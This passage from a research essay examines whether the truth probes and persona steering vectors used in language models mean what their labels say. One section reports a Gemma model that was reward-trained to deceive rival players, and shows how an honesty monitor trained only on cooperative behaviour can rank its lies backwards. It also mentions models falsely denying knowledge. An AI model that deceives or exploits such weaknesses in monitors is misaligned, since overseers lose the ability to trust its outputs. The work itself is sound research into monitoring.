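For allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a "truth probe" on these trials is the same calculation as training a "prescribed-answer probe". The two can be distinguished only on trials with rivals, where the labels are opposites and the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. The same ambiguity affects an honesty monitor that is trained only on a model's cooperative behaviour and then used to catch lies.

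Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it did so every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs, which means it ranked nearly every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. A developer who saw only the first probe's score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

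Jayabahu points out that the comparison between the two probes isn't quite fair. The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350, and only the mixed probe's examples included labelled rival trials. The experiment shows that the truth was recoverable, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials could not have settled which label the ally probe should follow, although they might have changed which one it did follow.

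Aliasing also doesn't guarantee that a probe will track the wrong property. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was. Probes trained on their ally trials predicted the truth on rival trials with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Separating truth from the prescribed answer still doesn't identify a unique truth direction. If a model stores the truth in two of its activations, as (0, 0) or (1, 1), then the probes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all classify every trial correctly. Truth may also still coincide with other properties. In this game, the true number is always the one written in the prompt, so the mixed probe may just be detecting a copy of that number.

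To test this, Jayabahu wrote a version in which the model has to work out the secret number, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. A mixed probe trained on this version did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at deeper layers, whereas a stated number was readable by layer 4, so the model evidently computes the answer and doesn't only copy it. But when Jayabahu applied the stated version's mixed direction to the inferred version in the reward-trained Gemma, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, even though both versions had separated truth from the prescribed answer.

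The mixed direction was the better probe, but it steered the model less than the ally direction did. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful at the strengths tested. Jayabahu also steered a Gemma model that deceived because of an instruction. In rival trials where the secret number was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 with the mixed direction and from 0.16 to 0.93 with the ally direction. Even the larger effect is weak evidence for a truth direction, because a vector that made the model more likely to answer "1" would have the same effect.

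### Frozen and refitted probes

To test whether different prompts change how a model represents the truth, a researcher can train a new probe for each prompt, or train one probe and keep it frozen. Jayabahu did both with Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and a game in which the model answers with the number itself. Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on one version and used the other 14 for testing. Every probe was trained only on ally trials.

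On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The gap was largest for one instruction where both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen one scored 0.986. Both probes were tested on identical activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes, and the low score doesn't show that the instruction inverted the model's representation of truth. Passing validation on cooperative data is therefore very weak evidence of how a probe will behave when the model lies.

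A frozen probe can miss information that is still present. Its score dropped to 0.282 on the inferred version of the game, but new probes trained on that version reached 1.000, so the information was there but no longer lay along the old direction. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores because a change in a frozen probe's score must come from the activations, while a change after refitting may also come from the probe.

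Aliasing might also explain some of the below-chance results in other studies, such as the finding that probes scored a model's false denials of knowledge as more honest than its honest answers. In most training data for honesty probes, the honest answer is also the one the situation calls for. But Jayabahu didn't re-examine those studies, and a probe can score below chance for other reasons.

### How often do researchers check?

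Social scientists often represent texts as vectors and use a geometric property of those vectors, such as the distance between two of them, to measure a concept like novelty or bias. These measures are closely related to steering directions. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social concepts, and records what evidence each paper gave that its measure was valid.

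| Evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable results | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure of the same concept | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Separation from accompanying attributes (discriminant validity) | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Most of the papers showed that their measure was stable, but none fully showed that it wasn't measuring something other than the trait, such as topic or style. Li and colleagues infer that two papers on "bias" may measure different mixtures of things under one name. They call this the jangle fallacy, although the standard term is the jingle fallacy.

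The zero partly reflects a strict standard, since 11 of the papers did make some attempt. The audit also covers only what the papers reported, and Li and colleagues don't report how well independent raters would agree on the coding. Their sample doesn't include steering vectors as such, so it can only suggest what a similar audit of those would find. Psychology has a similar problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

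An example from Li and colleagues shows why this check is hard to apply. They built a score for gratitude in short online comments and found that topic and style features accounted for 78 per cent of its variation, with topic responsible for nearly all of that. By their own test, this is a warning sign. But they computed the topic features from the words in the comments, and the highest-scoring comments were ones like "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", so some of what they counted as topic was probably gratitude itself. Messick noticed the same difficulty in education. Skill at explaining mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, to show that a direction measures only honesty, researchers must first decide whether, for example, admitting uncertainty is part of honesty or merely accompanies it.

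### Asking the model

Researchers who don't know what a vector represents might ask the model. One team tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the standard persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering with the evil vector worked well, and an AI judge rated the answers 93 out of 100 for evil on average. But when the team asked the steered model to describe itself, its replies were rather incoherent.

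They therefore taught the model a new word by training only the vector that represents the word, using text the model had written while steered towards evil. Then they switched off the steering and asked the model what the word meant. Its descriptions were mostly about existential dread and only secondarily about evil. It described the word for the sycophancy vector as something like "warmth". When they instead trained a word on the evil answers used to compute the vector, the model described ordinary evil.

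The model learned the word from steered text, which may contain side effects of steering, so these descriptions of the text may not describe the direction that produced it. They are more useful as hints about which accompanying attribute to test. The researchers asked the unsteered model for answers that were full of dread but not evil. These scored about as high along the evil vector as the steered answers did, yet the judge gave them only 19 out of 100 for evil, so a detector based on this vector would flag gloomy text that isn't evil. Answers that were warm but not sycophantic also scored high along the sycophancy vector, but their average grade for sycophancy was 55, compared with 89 under steering.

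When the researchers used an equally detailed prompt to ask for answers that were evil but free of dread, the answers scored almost as high. The vector responds to both evil and dread, just as the probes for service responded to food, so it would be a mistake to rename it the dread vector.

Other researchers use a natural language autoencoder, a separate system that puts activations into words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests these systems by adding steering vectors for several dozen concepts to a Qwen model's activations and checking whether the descriptions mention the concept. The researchers left out the xylophone vector because it didn't make the model produce text about xylophones. This is a reasonable way to test the autoencoder, but it assumes that a vector is correctly named if it steers successfully. If a description then mentions evil when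 researchers add the evil vector, the agreement isn't independent evidence for the vector's name.

Cronbach and Meehl explain how people can come to trust a new instrument more than the standard they first used to check it. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Later they trusted thermometers over their own skin because the readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. People could come to trust descriptions of steering vectors in the same way if the descriptions predicted what a vector responds to better than its label does. The model's own description of the "evil" vector gave reason to expect a high score for text that was merely full of dread, which the label did not.

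## Are differently named trait directions really different?

If the "evil" vector also responds to dread, vectors with different names may share much of their content. A developer might extract directions for honesty, politeness and agreeableness, treat them as three separate controls, and find that all three mostly make the model sound pleasant. This would be the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect the same problem in psychological tests.

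### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two questionnaires can correlate even if they measure unrelated traits, because some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. To address this, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods, such as self-reports and ratings by friends, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists several of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Repeated measurements of one trait by one method should correlate more highly than any other pair of measurements. Measurements of one trait by different methods should also correlate strongly, which is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires these correlations to be higher than those between different traits, whether the traits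 were measured by the same method or by different ones. Campbell and Fiske also expected the pattern of correlations among traits to be much the same for every method.

For steering directions, cosine similarity can replace correlation. In this invented example, a researcher extracts directions for three traits from role-play instructions (RP) and again from multiple-choice answers (MC). Each diagonal entry is the similarity between two versions of the same direction, extracted from separate sets of data.

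| | Honesty, RP | Politeness, RP | Agreeableness, RP | Honesty, MC | Politeness, MC | Agreeableness, MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, RP | 0.90 | | | | | |
| Politeness, RP | 0.20 | 0.90 | | | | |
| Agreeableness, RP | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.90 | | | |
| Honesty, MC | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | | |
| Politeness, MC | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | |
| Agreeableness, MC | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

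These numbers support treating the three traits as separate. The two honesty directions have a cosine similarity of 0.60, but neither has a similarity above 0.25 with any direction for another trait. Politeness and agreeableness are somewhat related under both methods. The choice of method has a small effect, since the similarity between each pair of traits is 0.10 higher within a method than across methods.

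The next table, also invented, shows a shared method effect.

| | Honesty, RP | Politeness, RP | Agreeableness, RP | Honesty, MC | Politeness, MC | Agreeableness, MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, RP | 0.90 | | | | | |
| Politeness, RP | 0.60 | 0.90 | | | | |
| Agreeableness, RP | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 | | | |
| Honesty, MC | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | | |
| Politeness, MC | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | |
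| Agreeableness, MC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Here the honesty direction from role-play is much closer to the politeness direction from role-play (0.60) than to the other honesty direction (0.20). Directions for different traits have almost nothing in common when they come from different methods, so most of the similarity within role-play comes from the role-play itself. A researcher who used only role-play might conclude that the three traits are nearly the same. Subtracting one set of activations from another cancels whatever the two sets share, so a method can affect the resulting direction only through something that differs between the sets. Role-play would introduce such a difference if the contrasting prompt for every trait told the model to play an unpleasant character.

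If the directions for politeness and agreeableness had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 both within and across methods, as high as the similarity between different estimates of either trait's own direction, the two names would probably refer to the same trait.

### Partial versions of the matrix

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an online guide to judging claims about the insides of models, sets up a matrix that compares methods for a single sparse-autoencoder feature. It completes only one comparison, between two training runs of the autoencoder, and the features from the two runs overlap to a low or moderate degree. No published study appears to have filled in the whole matrix for steering directions. Even a complete matrix would not show whether features with different names are different, because it compares methods for only one feature.

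Braun computed each steering vector from 500 pairs of activations, then compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs. This gives an idea of how much data a stable vector needs, but it overstates reliability because the full vector is computed partly from the same pairs as the subset vector. Even if the pairs had nothing in common, the cosine similarity for a subset of 150 would be √(150/500), or about 0.55, whereas vectors from two separate sets of pairs would have a similarity near zero.

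*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) comes closest to testing for method effects. Directions that changed the risks a model took were geometrically separate from directions that changed what it reported about itself. But among the self-report directions, those derived from risk dispositions overlapped with those derived from Big Five personality profiles. This looks like the second table, with self-report as the shared method. However, a person's Big Five profile is also related to their appetite for risk, so some of the overlap may be genuine.

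### Overlap among the Big Five directions

Most measurements of overlap use only one extraction method. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each Big Five trait as the difference in mean activations between texts labelled high and low on that trait. The table gives the cosine similarities between these directions. Neuroticism is reversed and relabelled emotional stability so that every direction points towards the end most people would consider desirable.

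| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Emotional stability | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

All ten values are positive, and they average 0.39. The single direction that best summarises all five vectors accounts for 52 per cent of their total squared length, compared with 20 per cent if the vectors were at right angles to each other.

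The paper's own evidence that the traits share a small subspace is weaker. Three principal components explain 93 to 96 per cent of the variance among the five vectors. But principal component analysis usually subtracts the vectors' mean, which leaves five vectors only four dimensions in which to vary. Three components would then explain 75 per cent of the variance even if the original vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other.

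The steered text also suggests that the directions mix traits to some extent. When the researchers steered a model towards low conscientiousness and asked how it would approach an essay, it planned badly, but it also wrote that it hated essays, expected to fail and "can't even think straight". That sounds at least as neurotic as careless. Perhaps the model links these traits, or perhaps the texts labelled low in conscientiousness also tended to be unhappy. All five directions came from one dataset and one formula, so we can't tell which from their cosine similarities.

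Other studies report much less overlap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly orthogonal Big Five directions, which worked well as probes but unreliably for steering. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that published findings on this conflict, and extracts directions for combinations of traits directly instead of relying on single-trait directions.

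*PERSONA* describes its ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five traits, as approximately orthogonal. Opposite ends, such as "nervous" and "calm", have strongly negative cosine similarities, as expected, but "nervous" and "careless" have a positive one. The paper suggests that the model learned this link from texts in which anxiety accompanies reduced attention, and reports that the side effects of such overlaps are predictable. Some side effects would be hard to detect, though, because the model already scored 96 for calm, 94 for dependable and 91 for compassionate without steering. A vector that also promoted one of these traits could hardly have raised its score.

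### Forcing directions apart

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues tried making the vectors orthogonal to prevent any side effects of overlap, but report a "substantial drop" in steering, without giving a figure. They instead separated only the pairs that overlapped most, and suggest that the shared parts are needed for coherent text.

Making trait vectors orthogonal would weaken their steering somewhat through geometry alone. Extraversion and openness have a cosine similarity of 0.68. If one removes the extraversion vector's component along openness, the remainder has a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73, with the original. At equal length, it pushes the activation only 73 per cent as far in the original direction. Turning both vectors away from each other by equal angles until they are orthogonal would change them less, leaving each with a cosine similarity of 0.93 with its original. Only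 a loss larger than the geometry predicts would suggest that the shared component contributes disproportionately to steering, and one can't tell without a figure for the loss.

Steering one trait can change others even when their directions are fully orthogonal. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found this in two models with about 8 billion parameters, after testing several degrees of separation between the trait directions.

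By contrast, *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports independent control of the Big Five traits with nearly orthogonal vectors. Its method trains the vectors one after another, accounting for how the earlier ones have already shifted the activations. The two findings are compatible, because vectors trained to work together may interfere less than vectors separated afterwards. This result shows that a model can support five fairly separate controls, but not that its own representations of the traits were separate.

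Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two ordinary persona vectors at once, testing every pair from 19 traits. They compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed strong, dominant if one stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points out of 100, and destructive if both lost more than 20. They called a trait "natural" if the model already shows it without steering, and "steerable" if steering brings it out.

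| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 35 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits combined cleanly. Some pairs must have failed because the traits conflict in meaning, since an answer can hardly be both somber and humorous. Others may have failed because the combined steering was too strong. The researchers added both vectors at full strength, so if the vectors were equally long and at right angles, their sum was about 1.4 times as long as either one. They did not test pairing a trait vector with a random one, so we can't tell how much of the interference is specific to the traits.

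### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide to side effects

To first order, adding a vector vᵢ changes the score for behaviour j by gⱼ·vᵢ, where gⱼ is the gradient of that score. Cosine similarity compares vᵢ with vⱼ, the vector used to steer behaviour j. The two comparisons agree only if vⱼ points along gⱼ, but vⱼ can steer behaviour j well without pointing in that direction.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. For thoroughness, the vector is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, −1). For admitting uncertainty, the vector is (0, 1) and the gradient is (1, 1).

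| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Admitting uncertainty, (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty are at right angles, and each increases its own behaviour. But steering towards thoroughness also makes the model admit more uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty makes it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it cannot predict opposite effects like these.

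Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found this pattern in Gemma-3-4B. They computed mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours in three models, steered with those that worked (about 50 per model), and had another model grade every behaviour in every answer. On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed the grades by about 0.007 points. When steering each of two behaviours significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

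Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23 per cent. Developers sometimes check a vector's similarity to the refusal direction for safety, but this similarity had no positive correlation with the vector's effect on refusals. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how the later layers transform a vector and then applying a probe for the other behaviour, which comes closer to measuring gⱼ·vᵢ. Their method predicted the right sign for 68 to 78 per cent of the side effects it flagged as large.

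Steering with a feature that tracks one concept can also change others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and trained sparse autoencoders on two small models' activations for them. Most of the features tracked only one of the four concepts. But when the researchers steered with the best feature for each concept, its effect on that concept was usually only 0.25 to 0.33 times its combined effect on the others. That total covers several other concepts, so a typical side effect was smaller than the intended effect, but still far from zero.

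They also steered with two features at once, and the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They call such features disjoint, which is different from independent. The two toy vectors are also disjoint but not independent: adding both changes thoroughness by 1 − 1 = 0, as the table predicts. So the vectors in *PERSONA* could have side effects even though they add up predictably. Mueller and colleagues used artificial sentences and set each feature to five times its normal maximum, so the side effects may differ in size in ordinary steering.

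Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, reports a more extreme case. Vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference had cosine similarities of at most 0.086, yet all five made a model stop asking the user for help, and even the deference vector made it less deferential. Yap concludes that all five act on one "agency axis".

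The measurements exaggerate this agreement. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything and as deferential if it did, so each score determines the other. A run in which the model did nothing also counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors had the largest effects on that score, but at most of the strengths tested they only stopped the model from asking and did not lead it to act instead. Yap tested no random vectors, which might have disrupted the model in the same way. The vectors also came from four different layers, which makes most of the cosine similarities hard to interpret. The vectors did differ in which tools they led the model to use. Under the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of the model's tool calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector, 88 per cent were web searches.

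Two directions can have a high cosine similarity and still change a trait in opposite ways. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the first number controls formality and the second controls how often the model admits mistakes, both vectors make the answers more formal, but (10, 1) makes the model admit more mistakes and (10, −1) makes it admit fewer. Two trait vectors from similar prompts could easily share a large stylistic part and differ in the smaller part that affects the trait.

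### A general factor for models?

All ten cosine similarities between the Big Five directions are positive once every direction points towards its desirable end. A similar pattern in test scores led Spearman to posit general intelligence. Some psychologists also find a general factor of personality in people, but they disagree about whether it is a real trait or reflects social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself favourably. In a model, a general factor could also reflect how closely the model behaves like its usual assistant character.

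In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The first principal component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the reviewer and consultant end. This component ranked the characters similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the main component had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

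They then computed an "Assistant Axis" directly, by subtracting the characters' average activation from the default assistant's. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. Adding the axis to models without assistant training made them describe themselves more like therapists and consultants, so the axis was not just a product of that training. In one of the models, the trait "transparent" lay near the assistant end, so a vector for honesty could partly be a vector for behaving like the default assistant. Removing the Assistant Axis from an honesty vector and steering with the remainder would show how much of the vector's effect depends on the axis.

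The Assistant Axis isn't quite a general factor in Spearman's sense, though. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of all the character vectors before looking for components, so the first component describes how the characters differ most, not what they have in common. It also needn't explain most of the variance. Depending on the model, it took between 4 and 19 components to explain 70 per cent.

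Other studies find different dominant dimensions. In Ong and colleagues' data, one pattern, running from long, helpful explanations to terse replies, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in side effects. Response length explains at most 19 per cent of the side effects, so the pattern involves more than length. The same pattern explains only 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in unsteered answers, which suggests that steering produces much of it. In Yap's data, the dominant dimension is acting without asking.

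These differences probably come from what the researchers measured. Yap's tasks offered a choice between asking and acting, Ong and colleagues graded chat answers, and Lu and colleagues compared characters. Spearman argued that any varied set of tests should measure the same general intelligence. A general factor for models should likewise be the same across varied sets of tests, but so far nobody has shown that these three dimensions are the same.

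### Thomson's objection

Even a general factor that appeared in every set of measurements need not have a single cause. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small overlapping causes can produce Spearman's correlations. Suppose that the mind has a large number N of independent elements, all equally important, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If two tests use shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements, they have about Np₁p₂ elements in common, and their correlation is about

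Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √p₁ × √p₂.

A single general factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ would give the same correlation. For example, tests that use 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the elements have pairwise correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, as they would if they loaded 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on general intelligence.

The same algebra applies to steering directions. Suppose each trait vector is a sum of many small features at right angles, such as warmth, hedging and tidy formatting. The cosine similarity between two vectors is then √p₁ × √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of all the features that each vector uses. The shared features must have the same sign in both vectors, or their contributions would cancel. This is likely if researchers point every vector towards the desirable end of its trait, because desirable examples tend to be warm, careful and tidy whatever the trait. Positive cosine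 similarities among trait directions are therefore weak evidence for a single underlying disposition.

Researchers can remove features from a model's activations, which Thomson couldn't do with the elements of a person's mind. Consider a case where the vectors for honesty, politeness and conscientiousness have a cosine similarity of 0.5 in each pair. If the similarity comes from one shared direction, removing what honesty and politeness have in common will reduce the similarity between politeness and conscientiousness to zero. On Thomson's account, each vector would instead use a random half of the features, so honesty and politeness would share a quarter of them. Conscientiousness would use only half of that quarter, so removing it would lower the cosine similarity between politeness and conscientiousness only from 0.50 to 0.41.

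The study of risk-taking includes a similar experiment. When the researchers removed any one of the other groups of self-report directions, the directions for risk dispositions kept 72 per cent of their effect on average. When they removed all the other groups together, 7 per cent remained, with an interval from −11 to 25. If the groups shared only one direction, removing the first group would already have removed much of that direction, and removing the rest would have reduced the effect less. The result fits several partial overlaps better, although steering effects don't have to follow the geometry this closely.

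### Screening for duplicates

Psychologists have too many scales to check every pair on human respondents, so they have begun to screen the wording first. A language model turns each questionnaire item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Scales with different names but very similar embeddings may be duplicates, and scales with the same name but dissimilar embeddings may measure different things. Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata used embeddings this way in 2025 to look for jingle and jangle fallacies across hundreds of scales.

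In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) present software that flags redundant items and runs a factor analysis on the similarities between embeddings. They tested it on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with answers from 874,434 people. Pairs of items with similar meanings tended to get similar answers, with a correlation of 0.46. The factor for openness closely matched the one from human answers (0.92 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the one for agreeableness did not (0.52), because most extraversion items blended with some agreeableness items.

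The screen barely distinguishes items about opposite ends of one trait, which had an average similarity of 0.58, from items about different traits, which averaged 0.57. It can also miss links between attributes that occur together in people but not in language. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in patients' answers but not in the wording of the items. They therefore recommend using the method to complement human data.

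Screening steering directions for near-duplicates would have one advantage over screening text embeddings, because the vectors for opposite traits usually point in opposite directions. The vectors would have to come from the same layer of the same model, and the screen would have to allow for noise. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.45, but re-estimating either one from new data of the same size would give a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to the original. Spearman's correction for unreliable tests divides 0.45 by √(0.5 × 0.5), which gives 0.90. The two directions might then be near-duplicates that looked distinct because the estimates were noisy.

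The screen would also need at least two extraction methods, to catch similarity caused by the method, and a check for similarity caused by the wording of the prompts. Researchers often have a language model write the contrasting prompts from a short description of each trait. If the descriptions of "polite" and "agreeable" are alike, the prompts will be too, and the directions may be similar even if the steered model treats the traits as different. Text embeddings of the prompts could show how much similarity to expect from the wording alone.

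Cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly, so researchers would then have to steer with each vector in the flagged pairs and grade a wide range of behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did. If the politeness and agreeableness vectors changed all of those behaviours in the same proportions, a developer would lose little by keeping only one.

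## Does a direction keep its meaning across personas, conversations and training?

A developer usually extracts a direction once, from the default assistant's answers to short prompts. It then has to work when the model plays a character, holds a long conversation or has been trained further, any of which may change what the direction tracks. Psychologists have the same problem when they give one questionnaire to people in different countries. They say a questionnaire has measurement invariance if people's answers relate to the trait in the same way in every group.

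### Structure, loadings and intercepts

A bathroom scale moved from a tiled floor to a carpet may stop responding to weight. It may also respond too weakly, so that an extra 10 kilograms raises the reading by only 8, or it may show 3 kilograms with nobody on it.

With an intercept added, the factor model for one question is

x = τ + λf + e,

where λ is the loading on the trait f, as before, and the intercept τ is the average answer of people whose trait score is 0. Psychologists check whether the same questions depend on the same trait in both groups, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts match. A scale that ignores weight has lost its structure, one that shows 8 kilograms for 10 has the wrong loading, and one that starts at 3 has the wrong intercept. Translation can easily change an intercept. If a translator turns "I get angry" into something closer to "I get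 annoyed", equally angry people will agree with it more readily, and their country will look angrier than it is.

The same checks apply to a direction used as a probe. The table gives invented average scores from one truth probe in five settings.

| Setting | False statements | True statements | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | −1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Role-play | 2 | 4 | The zero point |
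| Long conversation | −0.2 | 0.2 | The strength |
| After fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | The probe no longer separates them |
| Instruction to lie | 1 | −1 | The order |

If individual scores stay close to these averages, the AUROC is 1 in the first three settings. But a monitor that flags scores below −0.5 catches every false statement in ordinary chat and none in role-play or the long conversation. A high AUROC therefore shows that the structure is intact, but gives no information about the zero point and little about the strength.

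Even the chat format can shift a probe's zero point. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes on plain statements and tested them on similar statements in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.92, but all its scores shifted, so the researchers compared groups of statements instead of relying on raw scores. At layers 24 to 30, the probe did no better than chance.

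### Trait vectors under different personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extracted trait vectors from the default assistant and from the same model prompted to play other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the character, and the differences were consistent across traits and characters. These differences corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well they worked as probes. The study concludes that probes and steering vectors may get worse as a model moves away from its usual persona, which is when developers most need to monitor it.

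A vector extracted under a new persona can differ from the old one for several reasons. The model may now represent the trait along another direction, or it may keep the old direction but use it differently. Several good directions may also have existed all along, and the new data happened to yield a different one. The contrast can change too, since an assertive pirate differs from a timid one in swagger as well as assertiveness. The link with steering makes it unlikely that the differences are only noise, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

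### An experiment that separates the explanations

Suppose each activation in a toy model is two numbers. Before some change, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), so a probe along (1, 0) separates them. If the change moves the direction, true statements might end up at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The old probe then scores every statement 0, while a new probe along (0, 1) separates them perfectly.

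If the model instead always stored truth in both numbers, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both work before and after the change. One training run might produce the first probe and another the second, even though the model stored truth the same way throughout.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by applying both probes to both sets of activations, using statements whose truth the change shouldn't affect. They can then steer the changed model along the old direction to test whether later layers still respond to it the same way.

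| Explanation | Old probe on new activations | New probe on old activations | Steering along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction moved | Fails | Fails | Little effect |
| The new probe only looks different | Works | Works | Same effect as before |
| The direction stayed but the model uses it differently | Works | Works | Different effect |

The model's use of a direction can also change in a way that steering wouldn't reveal. Ordinary facts might stay where they were along the direction while one particular false claim moves in among the true statements. To detect this, researchers have to score that claim as well as the ordinary facts.

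For the probe comparisons, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 30 characters, including Charles Darwin, and trained a new truth probe for each fine-tuned model. At layer 30, the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. The table gives their average scores over 14,400 statements.

| | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
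| Fine-tuned model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

The average drops by 0.72 from the old probe on the original model to the new probe on the fine-tuned model. More than half of that drop comes from replacing the probe, which lowers the average by about 0.4 on either model. Two probes can therefore have almost the same direction but different zero points.

The directions differed more after Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains a model on a written description of a character's worldview and then on self-descriptions in that character's voice. At layer 56, the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.82 for the simpler fine-tuning. The researchers tested whether this training made the model treat a character's mistaken beliefs as true, such as Darwin's belief that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They measured how much further these beliefs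 had moved towards the true statements than other falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. On their scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

The new probe measured this gap at 0.20 and the old probe at only 0.04. When the researchers kept the old direction but reset the scale to fit the trained model's activations, the gap rose to 0.39. A change in the zero point can't explain the increase, because it would affect both groups of falsehoods equally. The likely explanation is a weaker loading, meaning that true and false statements were closer together along the old direction after training. If they were 10 units apart before training and 1 unit apart afterwards, a gap of 0.4 units would be 0.04 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new one. The old direction evidently still separated true from false statements, but much more weakly, as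 one would expect if the direction had partly moved.

### Emergent misalignment and the truth direction

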